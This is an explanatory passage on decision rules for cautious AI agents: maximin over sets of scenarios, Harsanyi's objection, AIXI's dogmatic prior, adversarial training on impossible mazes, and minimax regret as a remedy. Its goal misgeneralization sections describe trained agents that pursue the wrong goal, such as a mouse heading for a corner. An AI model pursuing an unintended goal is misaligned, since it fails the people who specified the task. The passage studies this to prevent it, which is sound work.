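A plausible set is *too broad* if it contains false scenarios and the agent would have chosen better without them. Suppose the delivery robot's true failure probability is 0.02, but its designer hesitates to rule much out and lets $p$ range from 0 to 0.5. The worst-case values are then −45 for the main road, −3 for the footpath and 0 for the depot. The robot stays at the depot and gives up 7.8 per trip, the true value of the road. If the range had stopped at 0.05, the robot would have taken the road.

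The effect of a broad set of scenarios depends on the agent's options. If no scenario lowers the payoff of some default action, such as staying at the depot, the agent may take that action every time. If every action has the same worst-case payoff, the maximin rule ranks them equally, and the agent's choice depends on something else. Learning can also stall, either because an idle agent collects no evidence or because its training consists of impossible tasks.

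### Staying put

If a robot never leaves the depot, its designer can easily notice and narrow the set. But inaction is safe only if no plausible scenario makes it disastrous. Suppose the robot is halfway over a railway crossing when a sensor fault makes its software widen the range of $p$ to 0.5. Driving on now has a worst-case payoff of −45, while stopping has a listed payoff of 0, so the robot stops on the rails. If a train arrives 30 percent of the time and a collision has a payoff of −100, the expected payoff of stopping is actually −30, compared with 7.8 for driving on.

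Adding the train that the designer forgot isn't enough to make the robot drive on. If the probability of a train can be anything up to 0.3, stopping has a worst case of −30, which is still better than the −45 for driving on. The robot drives on only if the designer also limits $p$ to less than about 0.36.

### Harsanyi's objection

The best-known objection to maximin is that it would make ordinary life impossible. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people who didn't know their own place in society would choose its institutions by maximin. The economist John Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that the rule is irrational.

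In Harsanyi's main example, someone living in New York has two job offers. One is tedious, badly paid and in New York. The other is excellent but in Chicago, and taking it requires a flight. The worst outcome of choosing New York is having a poor job, and the worst outcome of choosing Chicago is dying in a plane crash. Under maximin, the person must therefore take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, Harsanyi says, nobody could ever cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. He thinks the fault is that maximin lacks continuity, because an unfavorable event can determine the choice no matter how small its probability.

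One reply is that the example takes the worst case over outcomes, whereas the agents in this literature usually take it over probability distributions. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 10 more than the New York job and death is worth −1,000,000. If the plausible set allows every crash probability from 0 to 1, the worst case for Chicago is certain death. If the set caps that probability at one in a million, Chicago's expected value is still about 9 higher than New York's in the worst case, so a maximin agent takes the flight. The example is therefore an objection to a set that contains every distribution.

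Harsanyi's point about continuity still applies in another form. Suppose the traveler thinks there is one chance in a billion that a saboteur has tampered with the plane, and that a sabotaged plane crashes half the time. This lowers the expected value of the flight by about 0.0005. A maximin agent rejects the flight if the sabotage scenario is in its set, and otherwise ignores the scenario entirely. An infra-Bayesian mixture avoids this jump by giving the scenario a weight, but somebody has to choose that weight.

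Another reply is that aviation has a long safety record, so a crash is a poor example of Knightian uncertainty. Harsanyi concedes that maximin sometimes gives reasonable decisions, but only where expected utility would do about as well. Where the two rules differ greatly, he holds that expected utility is always the reasonable one. "Always" is too strong, because in the trap-bandit experiment a Bayesian that thought a common danger very unlikely had far more catastrophes than the worst-case agent. Harsanyi could blame the prior, since a Bayesian with a better one did just as well as the worst-case agent. The disagreement is then about whether anyone can supply a decent prior.

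Rawls had also warned that counterexamples may show only that a theory is wrong somewhere, when the question is which theory is the best approximation overall. Harsanyi answers that these counterexamples challenge the theory's most basic principle. A robot's designer can use Rawls's defense if the robot will only meet familiar situations, but not if the set of scenarios is broadened to cover unforeseen ones.

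A recent version of the worry appears in a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*. One respondent claims that when a set is broad enough to be of much use, every action looks catastrophic under maximin, and the agent picks the least catastrophic. The respondent adds that searching for an action with a low chance of harm "regardless of what the world is like" leads to complete paralysis. The respondent acknowledges not giving the argument for this and says supporters of infra-Bayesianism may have a response.

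The person who started the discussion defends sets of distributions, but with a different rule, *maximality*, which permits any option unless some other option is better under every distribution in the set. With $p$ between 0 and 0.5, it permits all three of the robot's options, because the road is best at 0, the footpath at 0.15 and the depot at 0.4. The poster accepts that a broad set may permit nearly everything, but argues that calling this a disaster assumes we already have some idea of what to do, and that people should fit their beliefs to the evidence rather than to their wish for guidance.

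That is a fair reply about belief, but a designer still has to build an agent that acts. The paralysis claim is also too general, because a robot that has failed on two of 100 trips can allow a wide margin for error and still take the footpath. The claim is more convincing for an agent that has a short record and can affect the world in many ways.

### When every action has the same worst case

If a cautious designer adds the meteor strike from the infra-Bayesian example to the robot's set without a weight, all three options have a worst case of −100. The robot's behavior then depends on how its program breaks ties. The table uses a nominal failure probability of 0.02 and a true probability of 0.15.

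| Tie-break | Choice | True value |
|---|---|---|
| First option on the list | road | −6.5 |
| Random | each option a third of the time | −1.53 |
| Highest expected value under the nominal model | road | −6.5 |
| Least activity | depot | 0 |

If the robot breaks ties with the nominal model, it becomes an ordinary expected-value maximizer that relies on the estimate its designer distrusted. With a set that ran only from 0 to 0.15, the robot would have taken the footpath and earned 1.9. Adding the hopeless scenario removed the protection that the rest of the set provided. The designer could instead break ties with a second maximin calculation that excludes that scenario, but that amounts to choosing a narrower set.

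Expected-value agents can be indifferent too. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealized agent that holds a prior over all computable environments and maximizes expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a prior under which every policy is optimal for an AIXI that cares only about its first $m$ steps. With two actions, the prior gives equal weight at each step to an environment and to a copy in which the actions have swapped effects. The agent therefore expects the same reward from both actions, and learning whether the effects were swapped at one step gives it no information about the next. Leike and Hutter call this prior unnatural, and it no longer guarantees indifference if the agent's lifetime grows beyond $m$.

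### Ruin for any departure

Their other construction, the *dogmatic prior*, can make AIXI follow almost any policy. Let $\pi$ be a computable policy and $\xi$ an ordinary prior mixture of environments. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The dogmatic prior puts weight $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ on $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ on $\xi$.

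While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts make the same predictions, so no evidence changes their shares. If the agent's total reward lies between 0 and 1, a departure from $\pi$ is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1<\varepsilon.$$

The agent therefore keeps following $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, it keeps following a policy that earns 0.06 even if another would earn nearly 1.

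AIXI needs a lopsided prior to behave like this, but a maximin agent only needs $\nu$ in its plausible set. Suppose $\pi$ earns 0.3, and the best alternative earns 1 if the threat is empty and 0 if it is real. An expected-value agent stays with $\pi$ only if it gives $\nu$ a probability above 0.7. A maximin agent with $\xi$ and $\nu$ in its set stays with $\pi$ however improbable $\nu$ is, because 0.3 is better than the alternative's worst case of 0.

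The proof holds even if $\pi$ is harmful. If $\pi$ sends the robot across the main road every day, the threat keeps the robot crossing. If the set is broad enough to contain such a threat for every policy, every policy has a worst case of 0, so the agent is again indifferent between them. Cohen and Hutter's doomed twins resemble $\nu$, but Cohen and Hutter's agent can turn to a mentor when every option looks ruinous.

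*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the standard remedy of making the agent explore, for example by Thompson sampling. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, an agent that samples between $\nu$ and $\xi$ will, about 5 percent of the time, act as if the threat were empty. Doing so once exposes an empty threat but ruins the agent if the threat is real.

An agent can also be pessimistic about its own future actions. In 2003, Chris Gaskett reported that extreme pessimism did harm in reinforcement learning, and proposed a compromise. His rule values the next state by giving weight $1-\kappa$ to its best action and $\kappa$ to its worst. Suppose the footpath runs beside a canal, where the best next action is worth 4 and the worst, driving into the water, is worth −100. The robot scores that stretch at $4-104\kappa$, which is negative once $\kappa$ exceeds about 0.04. At $\kappa=1$, it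 scores every spot where it could drive into the water as if it will.

### Why evidence may not narrow the set

A broad set can keep an agent from gathering the experience that would shrink it. Under the likelihood rule with $\alpha=0.1$, the robot stays at the depot until it has a record of seven clean trips. It makes no trips while it stays there, so the record has to come from somewhere else, such as other robots or a mentor. Zolanvari and Cherukuri's simulated robot had a similar problem when it stopped exploring at a large radius.

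Even plentiful evidence may not help. The standard way to update a set of probabilities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to update each member separately and drop only those that gave the evidence a probability of zero. Suppose one member puts all its probability on $p = 0.5$, meaning that each trip fails independently with probability 0.5. Under this member, the probability of another robot making 1,000 clean trips is $2^{-1000}$. Because that isn't zero, the member stays in the set after such a record. Its failure probability for the next trip is still 0.5, so the robot stays at the depot. The likelihood rule drops the same value of $p$ after four clean trips because it compares how well the scenarios fit the record.

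### Training on impossible mazes

Developers who train an agent against an adversary sometimes let the adversary choose the tasks. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) studies tasks with adjustable features, such as the positions of walls in a maze. Each setting of those features is a *level*, and the plausible set is all the levels the adversary may build. Under maximin training, the adversary gets more reward when the agent gets less, so it has an incentive to build mazes in which the agent can't reach the goal.

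Dennis and colleagues saw the same effect with a simulated one-legged robot. The adversary pushed on the robot's joints, and its strength rose from 10 to 100 percent of the robot's own over 300 rounds of training. Once the adversary had full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) measured how many impossible tasks such an adversary selects. The paper studies *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In its main example, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese.

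For maximin training, the adversary kept a store of 4,096 mazes and favored those in which the mouse earned least. About 18 percent of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner were unsolvable because walls cut off the cheese. In the adversary's store, the share was around 80 percent for most training mixtures, but it fell to about 50 percent when mazes with the cheese elsewhere became common, since walls cut off a corner more easily than an interior square. The trained mice did badly both when the cheese was away from the corner and on the ordinary mazes where heading for the corner would have been enough.

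Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the mice failed because they almost never received a reward. A learning program improves an agent by comparing behavior that earned more reward with behavior that earned less. If every attempt earns zero, the program has no difference to learn from. This can happen even in a solvable maze if the mouse never happens to reach the cheese.

The problem extends beyond the training program. If one plausible maze is unsolvable, every policy has a worst case of zero, so maximin ranks an expert mouse equal to one that never moves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general result: a policy can be optimal under maximin even if it does no better on any level than the best possible result on the hardest one, except where a level forces it to do better. Removing the unsolvable mazes therefore solves only part of the problem. If the hardest remaining maze takes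 60 steps, a mouse that takes 60 steps to finish every maze still has the best possible worst case.

### Judging actions by regret

One response is to stop penalizing the agent for results that no action could have improved. Leonard Savage's *minimax regret* rule does this by measuring each action's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best action in the same scenario, and picking the action whose largest regret is smallest. In an unsolvable maze, the best possible payoff is zero, so every policy has zero regret and the adversary gains nothing by choosing that maze.

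Dennis and colleagues illustrate the difference with two policies and two scenarios.

| | Payoff in scenario 1 | Payoff in scenario 2 | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Policy B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Maximin picks A to avoid losing 1 in a scenario where success is impossible anyway. Minimax regret picks B.

They also prove that minimax regret chooses a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a policy exists and success and failure are far enough apart. Let $G$ be the gap between the worst success and the best failure. The theorem requires that payoffs vary by less than $G$ among successes, and likewise among failures. A policy that always succeeds when it can then has a regret below $G$ everywhere, while a policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least $G$ there. Mazes fit this condition, but many safety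 problems don't. The delivery robot fails if it stays home, with a payoff of 0, or if it crashes on the main road, with a payoff of −100. These failures differ by 100, while staying home and a successful trip on the footpath differ by only 4.

The regret rule can still help the robot. With $p$ between 0 and 0.5, the best available payoff is 10 at $p=0$ and 0 at $p=0.5$. Each option's regret is largest at one end of the range, because the best payoff is convex in $p$ and the option's own payoff is linear.

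| | Regret at $p=0$ | Regret at $p=0.5$ | Largest regret | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 45 | 45 | −45 |
| Footpath | 6 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Depot | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Under maximin, the robot stays at the depot, while under minimax regret it takes the footpath. If the true failure probability is 0.02, the footpath earns 3.72 per trip. If it is 0.5, the footpath loses 3 per trip, whereas staying at the depot guarantees 0. A robot that may randomize can lower its largest regret slightly, to 5.625, by taking the road on one trip in 16.

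### Training by regret

To train agents this way, Dennis and colleagues added a second agent that cooperates with the adversary. They estimated regret as the second agent's reward minus the first agent's, so the adversary gained most from mazes that the second agent could solve and the first couldn't. They then tested the first agent on mazes designed by people, giving it ten attempts for each of five training runs.

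| Training method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 40% | 18% |
| Maximin | 10% | 0% |
| Random levels | 0% | 0% |

The comparison favors regret, although the regret-trained agent still failed most of the time.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether minimizing regret also prevents an agent from learning the wrong goal. Training on random levels aims for the highest average reward, and their theorem shows why this can fail. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of training mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may therefore produce this mouse, which fails when the cheese is elsewhere.

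By contrast, a policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward under every mixture of the levels. A mouse that can see the whole maze could in principle have no regret in any level, so the minimum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, and so at most $\varepsilon$ on average. The guarantee covers only levels the adversary can produce, and it assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels where the two goals differ.

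Experiments tested this on three tasks in which a mouse could learn the wrong goal. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner, so the mouse could learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. In the second, the cheese usually sat on a dish, so the mouse could learn to seek the dish. In the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests and could learn to hoard keys. The share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one varied from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

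With random levels, the mouse learned the wrong goal until that share reached about 10 percent in the corner and key tasks and 1 percent in the dish task. With regret-based methods, it learned the right goal at lower shares in most cases, and in the corner task all of these methods worked at 1 percent. The best adversary could both edit and replay mazes, and its regret values were exact because a separate program calculated the best possible return. With that adversary, the mouse learned the right goal in every task at every share above zero.

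At a share of zero, no original maze revealed the mistake, so success depended on what the adversary's edits could do. Training worked when the edits could move the cheese anywhere, but if they couldn't move it away from the corner, the adversary never produced a maze that revealed the mistake. Regret therefore made training less sensitive to impossible levels, but the adversary still had to be able to produce the levels that exposed the wrong goal.

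### Objections to regret

Broad sets cause a different problem for minimax regret, because fanciful gains can determine the decision. Suppose the robot could also cross a frozen canal, which the designer thinks might be worth anything from −100 to 500. If the canal is worth 500, every other option has a regret of at least 490. The canal's own largest regret is 110, when it is worth −100 and the road would have earned 10. The minimax-regret robot therefore crosses the canal. A maximin robot stays at the depot, because a scenario with a large gain never lowers an action's minimum.

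The choice also depends on which options are available, including those the agent rejects. Suppose the robot could instead spend the day recovering stranded robots, which is worth $-20+56p$. This loses 20 when nothing fails and earns 8 at $p=0.5$. The best payoff at $p=0.5$ is now 8 instead of 0, which raises the footpath's largest regret from 6 to 11. The depot's largest regret stays at 10, and recovery's is 30. Adding recovery therefore makes the robot stay at the depot, even though it doesn't choose recovery. Under maximin, adding an option that the agent rejects never changes its choice among the others.

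To calculate regret, a designer also has to know how well the best policy would do. A program can work this out in a small maze, but nobody can for most real tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' more practical adversary estimated it using the highest return the mouse had achieved on each level. In the key task, the mouse rarely achieved a high return by chance on the revealing levels, so the estimate was misleadingly low. Training with the editing adversary then worked less well than training on random levels.

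Finally, training by regret can stall even when regret is calculated exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze whose goal is at the end of one arm, out of the agent's sight. The agent earns 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. The best it can do is guess, which earns 0 on average. A policy that happened to choose the correct arm would earn 1, so the agent has an unavoidable regret of 1.

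Suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes worth 0.9, where the agent's regret is at most 0.9. The adversary then chooses only T-mazes, from which the agent can learn nothing more. An agent that never learned to solve ordinary mazes has the same largest regret as one that solves them all, so chance and the starting point of training determine which one the developer gets.

Beukman and colleagues tested this with a game of 64 levers, one of them correct. In some levels the agent could see which lever was correct, and in others it had to guess for stakes ten times as high. Guessing had an unavoidable regret of about 19.7, while regret in the easier levels couldn't exceed 2. The regret-trained agent practiced almost entirely on the guessing levels and failed at the levels where the answer was visible.

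In a related test, simulated robots had to walk under disturbances, but the adversary could also choose levels where the robot had to guess a hidden action. A four-legged robot scored −50 after regret training and −49 after maximin training, so neither rule prevented the problem.

The proposed remedy is to train in rounds. Once the agent's largest regret is as small as possible, the program fixes the agent's behavior in the levels used in that round. It then minimizes the largest regret over the remaining levels that the agent can tell apart from those, and repeats. The refined agent got every visible lever right, and the four-legged robot scored 257. The method requires knowing what observations each level could produce, which is hard to establish outside a simulation.

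Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to show the problem, which they say has not mattered much in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that current estimates of regret are too inaccurate for the adversary to settle on hopeless levels, so the researchers expect the problem to grow as the estimates improve.
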